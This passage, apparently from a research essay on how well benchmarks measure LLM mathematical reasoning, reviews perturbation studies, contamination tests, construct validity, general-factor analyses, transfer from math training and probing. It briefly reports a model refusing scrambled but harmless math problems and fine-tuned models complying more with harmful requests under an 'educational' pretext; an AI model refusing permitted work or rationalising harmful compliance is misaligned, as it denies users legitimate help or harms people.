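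GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. Their accuracy on the full set fell by about as much as in Apple's results. Their accuracy on the 117 questions fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

In one of the kept clauses, four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but the problem only requires a count. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a player's baskets turn out on review to be worth two points each instead of three. This could change the total, so a model that uses the clause is arguably right.

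This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but it has weaknesses. A language model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's. Claude Opus and another model sorted them, and their labels agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. This disagreement matters less because the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. However, 117 questions are too few to detect a small effect. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points either way, before allowing for shared templates.

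The filter may also have removed the most misleading distractors along with the ambiguous ones. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a clause about what an item cost last month, which most people would probably ignore. If language models tend to misread the same clauses, using one to choose the clear cases will favour questions that other models get right. Human ratings would be a better basis for the selection, ideally from people who don't know how the models answered.

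### New numbers without large ones

If large integers cause the drop, keeping the new numbers small should remove most of it. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* with three open-weight models: GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion).

Their software uses a language model to express each problem as a formula and checks that the original numbers give the original answer. It then picks new numbers, recalculates the answer from the formula and edits the text. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, so the total is 36. The edits are easy to get wrong because the same quantity may appear twice in a problem. After strict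 checks, 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems remained, compared with 570 of 593 from MultiArith.

On the remapped GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma 4 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points. They measure every drop from 100% because they used only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved, but the other two models hadn't solved all of them.

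In the first round, GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems and Gemma 4 solved 1,627. The number that both models solved must therefore be between 1,512, if Gemma 4 solved all 115 problems that GPT-OSS failed, and 1,627, if it solved none of them.

| Model | Originals solved, of the 1,885 (%) | Remapped problems solved (%) | Drop (points) | Reported drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 100 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
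| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 to 88 | 80.6 | 1 to 7 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 80 to 86 | 74.2 | 6 to 12 | 25.8 |

These ranges assume that the 732 remaining problems are typical of the 1,885. Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably too high, because some of the problems a model got right on one run were lucky answers. The model would get a few of them wrong on a second run even if the problems were unchanged, so a better comparison would be with that second run.

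On the shorter problems in MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models solved between 96.6% and 100% of the remapped versions. DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 92% of the MAWPS originals that Barker and colleagues started from, but 96.6% of the remapped ones, so it probably did better with the new numbers. Some of its failures on the originals may have had little to do with mathematics. Barker and colleagues note that reasoning models sometimes write so much that the software cuts them off before they answer.

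Small new numbers barely affect accuracy on short problems but probably reduce it on GSM8K. Memorised answers may be part of the reason. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems, so at least 681 of the 2,000 problems came from the training set, which developers are free to train on.

### Competition problems

Grade-school arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about stronger models, so recent studies edit competition problems. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) collected 1,051 problems from the 1938 to 2024 Putnam, an annual mathematics competition for university students, and made five new versions of each. Four versions only rename the variables, for example to a string of random characters. The fifth changes the constants but keeps the main steps of the solution.

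They tested 18 models from 2025. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in per cent. The last column is the share of the original score that each model lost when the constants changed.

| Model | Original | Random names | New constants | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 73 | 64 | 19% |
| o3 | 52 | 47 | 39 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27 | 21 | 14 | 48% |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 28 | 27 | 15 | 47% |
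| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 27 | 23 | 13 | 53% |

Each of these models scored 13 to 15 points lower when the constants were changed, but the two strongest lost a much smaller share of their original scores than the others. Claude Opus 4 isn't open-weight but did about as badly as the two open-weight models, so a model's strength seems to matter more here than whether its weights are open.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation, because books have printed Putnam problems and solutions for decades. Harder arithmetic probably isn't the main cause. Hao and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found nearly the same proportions in every version, with faulty logic making up about three fifths. If the new constants had mainly made the arithmetic harder, the share of arithmetic errors should have risen.

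Another possibility is that some of the new problems are flawed. OpenAI's o3 wrote them, and five copies of o3 had to approve each one unanimously, twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem would get through less than once in ten billion tries. But they assume that the judges make independent errors, which is unlikely for copies of the same model, and that each judge wrongly accepts a flawed problem 4% of the time. The 4% figure comes from an audit of 25 rejected problems, which can show how often the judges turn down good problems but not how often they accept flawed ones. Better evidence comes from a human check of 10% of the new problems, which found no substantive errors.

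Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, avoided larger numbers by rearranging the existing ones. In the sticker problem, Mia could start with 13, buy 30 and give away 30, which leaves 13. The digit load stays at 4.07. They made three such versions, three paraphrases and five translations of each of 100 problems, 40 from the 2023 AMC contest and 60 from the harder 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. They tested small open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, at various stages of training, on these variants.

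Li and colleagues counted a version as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. The released Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved at least one paraphrase of 90 problems, and all three paraphrases of 87. They call a problem "fragile" if a model solves some versions of it but not all. The share of fragile problems was 3% for this model and 56% for a DeepSeek model trained for mathematics.

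A high fragility figure can come from luck alone. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, however the problem is worded. In 16 attempts per version, it will solve a given version at least once about 81% of the time, and will solve all three versions at least once each about 54% of the time. Its results would look 46% fragile even though the wording made no difference. The DeepSeek model solved about 10% of the originals on a single attempt, so its 56% fragility figure may have little to do with wording.

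For this reason, Li and colleagues also split 48 attempts at the unchanged problem into three batches of 16 and treated them like three versions. As a model got better during training, it became more consistent across these batches, just as it did across the paraphrases and the rearranged numbers. For these models, then, a lot of the apparent fragility is probably just a low chance of solving the problem at all.

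Frontier and open-weight models differ most when the edits scramble the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. These include reversing the words, writing the text back and forth across a grid, and alternating its letters with those of another problem. The prompt usually explained how to decode the text.

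GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models lost much more: Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes Claude look bad at mathematics on problems it may not have attempted.

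These tests measure decoding and mathematics together. When the text ran back and forth in rows, Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran up and down in columns, they solved 65% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid or from running out of space to solve the problem after a long decoding. All the models did fairly well on milder edits, such as inserting "not not" before a word or replacing words with substitutes that the prompt defined. These edits are the closest to ordinary rewording, so they are better evidence of whether a model depends on exact phrasing.

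Golikov and colleagues therefore ran another test that needed no decoding. They put several unchanged problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on that problem than when given it alone. An unchanged problem can thus become harder because of what the model has just written, which is another reason to be careful about attributing a drop in scores to memorised questions.

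### Fresh questions as a test for contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Developers usually look for it by searching the data for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't do it unless the developer publishes the data.

Outsiders can instead test whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to a question, since language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Li and colleagues checked how well this works by deliberately contaminating three models. They trained the models on just 200 problems, repeating them 10 or 20 times, and then tried to tell those problems apart from 200 others.

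Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen seen problem above an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. One model already had a score of 0.65 before the extra training, so even the highest score wasn't a sign of memorisation. For the other two models, repeating the problems 20 times raised one method's score by only 0.03 or 0.04. A finding of "no sign of contamination" from such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems.

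Writing new questions is slower but more reliable. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that the team commissioned to match GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed.

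The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

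The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 to 1,300 questions in each set and accuracy near 80%, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about three points. A drop of 8 points is well outside that margin, but a drop of 1 or 2 points in any single model could be due to chance.

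Zhang and colleagues thought that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of them. They considered this more likely than the alternative, that frontier developers were more careful to remove test questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd if the company had cleaned the data only for its largest model. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since they couldn't examine the training data.

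Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with larger drops assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test questions. The rank correlation was 0.36, so contamination seems to explain part of the drops. But Llemma, an open model for mathematics, had almost no drop, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K questions in its training data. Another model had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions fairly low probabilities. The researchers suggest that developers can tune a model to a test without its questions leaking into the training data, for example by collecting similar training problems or by releasing whichever version scores best on the test.

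Less careful comparisons can't isolate contamination in this way. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier study, which changed the numbers in problems from MATH (the source of MATH-500), found signs of substantial contamination, even in frontier models. But as the Putnam results show, a drop on new numbers could have other causes. Hao and colleagues summarise another study, in which models lost 12 to 16 points on harder, edited versions of the most difficult MATH problems. The added difficulty would have caused some of that loss even without contamination.

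New competitions give evaluators free, fresh questions every year. AIME 2026 was held after the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested were released, so its questions can't have been in the models' training data. The smaller released model solved 88% of the AMC 2023 problems on a single attempt and 56% of those from AIME 2025 and 2026. AMC 2023 may well be in its training data, but AMC is also much easier than AIME, and the AIME figure combines both years. A fairer test would compare AIME 2026 with earlier AIME contests, using human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty.

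New questions can also end up in the training data of later models once they are published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025.

### Memorised answers and familiar problem types

A model that has memorised the sticker problem's answer will give 47 whatever the numbers are, which is wrong for 42, 7 and 9. A model that has instead been trained on thousands of stories in which someone has some things, gets more and gives some away will correctly answer 40, because it has learned a method, although perhaps one that works only for stories like these.

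Changing the steps in a problem can show how far a model's method extends. Suppose Mia gives away 13 stickers, buys 30 and ends up with 47, and the question asks how many she had at first. The answer is 30. A model that adds whatever Mia buys and subtracts whatever she gives away would have passed every test that changed only the numbers, but here it would calculate 47 + 30 − 13 and get 64.

A model that has memorised a solution and copies its steps with the new numbers falls between these cases. It will do well as long as the steps still apply, but a small change may cause a large failure, for example when a condition no longer holds or a discount applies only above a certain price. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected something close to this, and neither paraphrasing a question nor changing its numbers can rule it out.

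GSM1k can detect memorised answers but not dependence on a familiar problem type, because its problems were written to imitate those in GSM8K. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it can't have been relying mainly on memorised answers. It may have relied on having seen many similar problems. Its score would still be a good basis for a claim about grade-school word problems, but an evaluator would have to test problems that need a different method before making a claim about those.

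## From word problems to reasoning in general

Papers often claim more than skill at word problems, for example that a training method improves "reasoning". Such a claim can't be tested with more word problems. It depends on the suite's construct validity, which is whether the suite measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model benchmarks (published test suites). The table gives the four kinds of validity most relevant to word problems.

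| Kind of validity | Requirement | Word-problem example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover every important part of the ability | A test of school arithmetic should include fractions and division as well as sums like Mia's |
| Convergent | Scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability | Models that do well on GSM8K also do well on SVAMP |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | GSM8K scores track SVAMP scores more closely than scores on a geography quiz |
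| Predictive | Scores forecast performance outside the test | Models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes when splitting a restaurant bill |

A suite can be valid for one claim and not for another. MultiArith covers two-step school arithmetic well but covers reasoning in general badly.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that scores on MATH should correlate more strongly with scores on another mathematics suite than with scores on a history quiz. This requirement, called discriminant validity, is easy to overlook. If MATH scores don't meet it, they give no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability and may only reflect how well a model does on benchmarks generally.

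### The argument from a score to an ability

The usual argument from a high score to a general ability has three premises.

1. A model can't solve the items without reasoning.
2. This model solves them by reasoning.
3. Other tasks, such as logic puzzles and scientific questions, need the same ability.

If all of these hold, the score measures reasoning.

Most word problems need more than recall, but they need several skills at once. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K tests reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic together, and they recommend measuring how much each contributes. Two models could both score 80%, with one failing items because it misreads long stories and the other because it multiplies badly. Patel and colleagues deleted the questions from items in older suites and found that models could still solve some of them.

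The AIME's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, because contestants can't use calculators. Bean and colleagues argue that scores on such problems wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. A suite made only of AIME problems therefore doesn't test part of what most people would consider mathematical ability.

It is harder to tell whether a model solves the items by reasoning, because a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Tests with new numbers suggest that most models aren't relying mainly on memorised answers, but they may be applying a method learned for a familiar type of story. That counts as reasoning if the term means applying rules to new values, but not if it requires working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and no score can settle which definition is right. Bean and colleagues suggest that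 authors at least state what they exclude, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

The claim that other tasks need the same ability is easier to test. If it is true, models that are good at word problems should also be good at those tasks, and training a model on mathematics should help it with them.

### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark suite usually do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight suites had enough data to compare, and the correlations between all 28 pairs were positive, with an average of 0.82. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a "general intelligence", or g, to explain it.

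A common way to measure the pattern is to find the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If five suites ranked and spaced the models identically, it would capture 100%. If the scores were unrelated and there were many models, it would capture little more than 20%. Krakauer found that it captured 90% for 19 models on five suites (GSM8K, MATH, and one each for general knowledge, graduate science and programming). The usual figure for batteries of human tests is 40% to 60%.

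Larger samples give lower but still high figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on another dataset.

Composite indices work because, if one number captures most of the variation in scores, it predicts a model's score on each suite fairly well. Krakauer rescales the first component so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, gets 100, which puts GPT-4 at 58.

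These results are good evidence for convergent validity but poor evidence for discriminant validity. In Krakauer's data, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixed collection of puzzles that includes sarcasm and film recommendations, are one of two pairs that share the highest correlation, 0.96. GSM8K therefore correlated with BBH at least as strongly as with MATH. In the five-suite analysis, the second component puts the two mathematics suites on opposite sides, with GSM8K next to programming and MATH next to graduate science. This split seems to reflect difficulty more than subject, although the component explains only 7% of the variation.

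Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four suites, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four unrelated sets of scores for four models would typically give about 60%, so the 64% is weak evidence for a general factor, and the fall from 92% is weak evidence that one has broken up.

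### Other reasons for a correlation

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Training plays a similar role to age in language models. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, that models train on overlapping text from the internet, and that developers tune them to well-known benchmarks. If two otherwise unrelated skills each have a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of training, they will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, even if getting better at one does nothing for the other. This is about the average correlation in Krakauer's data.

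Counting models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are no more independent than variants of one template.

Kearns checked how much of the correlation comes from model size, using 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for parameter count. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Parameter count accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on each subtask. If size were the only thing the subtasks shared, hardly any pair would have a correlation above about 0.5, and most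 would be well below that.

Whatever else they share could be a general ability, better training data, or more practice at answering multiple-choice questions. Correlations across models can't distinguish between these.

### Factor models and structured capabilities

A factor model tries to estimate the abilities behind the scores. For suite i, it assumes that a model's score is

xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

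Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the model's levels of a few hidden abilities. Each loading L is how strongly the suite depends on an ability, and eᵢ is the effect of anything specific to the suite, such as an awkward answer format. Only the scores are known, so the analyst looks for the abilities and loadings that best reproduce the correlations between suites. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that this separates what tasks have in common from what is specific to each. Principal component analysis doesn't, so oddities of individual suites can affect the estimated abilities.

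Hardy and colleagues compared six arrangements of factors. A single general factor predicted held-out answers less well than a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer, the general factor ranked the right one as more likely to be correct 90% of the time, and the separate factors did so 95% of the time. But separate, unrelated factors reproduced the correlations between items poorly. An arrangement with one general factor plus one for each benchmark did well on both measures, though some items were still more strongly related than the factors could explain. Hardy and colleagues also found that the gains from making models larger aren't uniform, and that progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another.

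Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. To test this, Kearns built a "structured capabilities model", which changes an ordinary factor model in two ways. Each hidden ability depends partly on parameter count, and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, since they can't go above 100% or much below chance. In an ordinary factor model of the BBH data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Roughly, these correspond to simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning and logic, and keeping track of several steps.

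Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by leaving out parameter count. The results don't quite support that, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without parameter count gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the factor. The model also allows its factors to correlate, so they may still have something general in common.

A better test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task that was not used to estimate them. Kearns hid each BBH subtask in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how it related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. After a transformation that straightens the S-curve, the average squared errors were 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

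The difference between the first two figures isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, working out from a list of someone's activities when they were free, accounts for 70% of that difference. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The advantage over parameter count is much larger, so scores on 18 kinds of puzzle help predict the score on a nineteenth. But all 19 come from one benchmark and use multiple choice, so predicting one from the rest is far easier than using GSM8K scores to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

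### Whether learning mathematics helps elsewhere

An experiment can avoid the problem of shared causes by training a model on mathematics and comparing it with a similar model without that training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for several kinds of training in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* They tested the models on eight suites of logic, science, common sense and mixed puzzles. All the models in the first comparison also trained on the same general conversations, so that they would still follow ordinary instructions.

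The table is calculated from their scores and shows changes in percentage points relative to the model without the mathematics.

| Added training | GSM8K | Average of the eight other suites | Suites up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mathematical text (DeepSeekMath) | +17.9 | +2.1 | 6 / 2 |
| Raw mathematical text (Rho-Math) | +24.1 | −1.3 | 4 / 4 |
| Science and mathematics questions (MAmmoTH2) | +22.9 | −0.1 | 4 / 3 |
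| Short written solutions | +31.7 | −1.2 | 2 / 6 |
| Short solutions with code | +27.2 | −0.6 | 2 / 6 |

GSM8K scores rose by 18 to 32 points, while the average on the other benchmarks barely changed. The training that raised GSM8K scores the most made the model slightly worse elsewhere. Scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, fell for all five models. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose for four of them, but none got above 8%. DeepSeekMath's largest gains were on two science suites, and these may come from facts in its training text rather than better reasoning.

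Training on longer solutions gave a different result. LIMO is a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems, with long solutions that include checks and revisions of earlier steps. Fine-tuning raised its score from 26.4% to 44.5% on ZebraLogic, from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA (logical reading questions) and from 50.0% to 55.1% on a graduate science test. Its GSM8K score fell from 95.9% to 94.5%, so GSM8K alone would not have shown these gains.

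Zhou and colleagues then repeated the training of s1.1, a similar model trained on 1,000 problems, using solutions that GPT-4o had shortened. On LogiQA, the original version scored 73.9%, the shortened version 59.6% and the untrained model 65.4%. The training questions were the same, so the form of the solutions made the difference. LIMO's answers on LogiQA were more than five times as long as before training. The training may therefore have mostly taught the model to spend longer on a problem, which lets it use abilities it already had.

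In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on worked examples, produces this kind of transfer. They trained base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had got worse at some tasks. With more passes, its programming and science scores fell and then rose above their starting level. Results from the first pass alone would have suggested that the training doesn't transfer.

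Training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems raised the score on the science test to 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 problems raised it to only 46.8%.

They also varied the training data. These are the 14-billion-parameter model's scores, in per cent, after eight passes.

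| Training data | MATH-500 | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same, final write-up only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, short human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It contains no science, yet training on it raised the science score by nine points. Ren and colleagues think models learn procedures from it, such as backing out of a dead end and checking a result. Base models may instead learn to finish their answers in a form the script can read. That probably explains some of the gain, but training on final write-ups should teach the same thing, and it raised the science score by only four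 points.

The results also depended on the base model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test after the same mathematics training, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that it imitated the style of careful reasoning without learning the procedures. After training on long solutions, models also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after first justifying the answer as being "for educational purposes".

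Word problems and other tasks therefore draw on some of the same skills, at least in larger models that reason at length. But a gain on GSM8K isn't evidence that those skills improved. Ren and colleagues could establish the transfer only by testing the models directly on programming and science.

### Tasks without arithmetic

To separate reasoning from mathematics, an evaluator needs tasks that require reasoning but not mathematics. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) provide some in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, although they built them to test whether models can follow a rule when familiar patterns in language favour a different output. Each prompt describes an invented language without giving examples of correct output, and the tasks avoid counting and mathematics.

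One test prompt lists pairs of letters that are rare in English and asks for a story in a language built from them. A control prompt includes the same list but asks for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's median response, 57% of letter pairs came from the list in the test and 0.2% in the control. The model was therefore following the instruction, since merely echoing the prompt would have produced the pairs in both cases. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, and some models still got it exactly right.

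This is good evidence that the models can apply a new rule from a description alone. Zimmerman and colleagues call it an existence proof and make no claim about reasoning in general. The evidence doesn't show that a model uses this ability on GSM8K, where familiar patterns usually lead to the right answer.

The tasks would make a useful test of discriminant validity. If GSM8K measured general reasoning, its scores should predict success on these tasks nearly as well as they predict success on another mathematics suite. Zimmerman and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their five models, counting Qwen twice (with and without its thinking mode), would be too few for it. The models are also old for a 2026 paper. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zimmerman and colleagues included a plain Llama base model because they wanted systems close to pure next-word prediction. Failures on the harder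 tasks are therefore weak evidence about current models.

Mathematics itself may not be a single ability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He observed that models' most famous results up to then were mostly examples and counterexamples, such as the first non-sofic group, a long-sought object in group theory. The theorems that models had proved were, in his view, mainly less striking.

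Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for counterexamples. More likely, they know a great deal of mathematics and can try a huge number of ideas quickly, which suits problems where a fairly standard approach eventually works. Human mathematicians seemed better at sensing early which approaches were worth pursuing. Two solvers with the same score could therefore have quite different strengths, and would perform differently on problems with too many possible approaches to search.

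Gowers offered this as a guess about early August 2026, based on experts' reactions and personal experience with ChatGPT, and expected models to improve quickly. AI systems are now proving long-standing conjectures, so the profile may already be more even. As with word problems, it would still be hard to confirm how a model found a proof, because an idea that looks original may be in its training data.

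### When a low score misleads

A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who mishears a question and answers it wrongly may still know the subject. With language models, answer formats and complicated instructions commonly cause such failures. According to Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured format, which can be difficult in itself, and complex instructions tend to hurt weaker models most.

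Zhou and colleagues, for example, tested their models on GSM8K and on a multiple-choice version of it. If there are four options, a model that can solve 67.9% of the problems and guesses the rest should score about 76% on the multiple-choice version. The model trained on solutions with code scored 67.9% on the original but only 65.8% on multiple choice, probably because it had trouble matching its working to a letter. Mistral-7B without the mathematics training scored 40.7% on the original and 56.7% on multiple choice, which is close to what it would get by guessing on the problems it couldn't solve. Testing only on multiple choice would have shown a gap of 9 points between the two models instead of 27.

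Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra demands separately. If a suite requires a strict format, an evaluator can first check whether the model can produce that format for trivial questions, and let it retry when only the format is wrong. Repeated attempts also help. In one study that Bean and colleagues describe, the best results came from outputs that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but usually failed.

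A defender of a model could use this argument to explain away any failure, so it is convincing only if removing the supposed obstacle raises the score. If a model still fails after the evaluator simplifies the instructions, accepts any format and allows enough space for working, the most likely explanation is that it can't do the task. For someone who needs a correct answer the first time, a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is also not much better than one that never succeeds.

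### How benchmark authors deal with validity

To see how often benchmark authors consider these problems, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each. Reasoning benchmarks made up 18.5% of the total.

The choice of items often gave little basis for generalising. Of the papers, 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used such data for some of their items. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of possible items. About 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

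These percentages are approximate. A single expert made the main assessment of most papers, and when two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other demands, sample items that represent the task, and explain any reuse of older data. They also recommend preparing for contamination, reporting uncertainty, analysing errors, and arguing explicitly that the benchmark is valid for its purpose.

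For GSM8K, this could mean letting a model give its answer as an expression, such as 30 + 30 − 13, and leaving the calculation to the scoring script, so that slips in arithmetic wouldn't count as failures of reasoning. The suite could also include reworded questions and keep some items private. Cobbe and colleagues could also have analysed the errors, which might have shown whether models failed at reading, planning or calculation. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they think papers that go on to discuss logical reasoning should explain how it relates to solving school problems.

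## Reading an answer that depends on the problem's numbers

The intermediate total in Mia's sticker problem is 60. A probe that reads 60 from a hidden state may be adding copies of the two 30s itself, rather than reading a total the model has computed. Whether it can do this depends on how the state represents the numbers and which value the probe has to read.

### A probe that does the adding

Let a be the number of stickers Mia has and b the number she buys, and suppose that the hidden state is

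h = a·u + b·v + r

Here u and v are fixed vectors, and r is the rest of the state, which depends on the names, objects and wording. Each number has a linear code, because raising a by 1 always adds u to the state. The model has stored both numbers without adding them.

A regression multiplies the state by a weight vector w to get its prediction. If u, v and the directions in which r varies are linearly independent, there is a w for which w·u = 1, w·v = 1 and w·r = 0. Then

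w·h = a + b

so the regression reads the sum perfectly. If the state also holds a linear code of c, the number Mia gives away, a weight of −1 on that code lets the regression read the final answer, 47.

Many probes are classifiers, which score every candidate answer and pick the highest. A linear classifier can read the sum too, by giving each candidate s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

A candidate answer s scores (a + b)² − (a + b − s)², which is largest when s = a + b. For 30 + 30, the candidate 60 scores 3,600, while 59 and 61 each score 3,599. If all the scores are multiplied by a large number, a logistic regression assigns 60 a probability close to 1.

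Testing such a probe on new numbers or new stories won't reveal the problem, because the same weights work for any a and b. Products can be ambiguous in the same way. If the state holds log a and log b, a regression can add them to get log(ab), the logarithm of the product.

### Last digits and carries

The last digit of a sum is harder to read from copies. If single-digit numbers have linear codes, the pair (2, 3) lies exactly halfway between (0, 0) and (4, 6), whose sums both end in 0. A linear classifier's scores at the halfway point are the averages of its scores at the two ends. If 0 scores highest at both ends, it also scores highest halfway, where the right answer is 5. So no linear classifier can get every last digit right from these copies.

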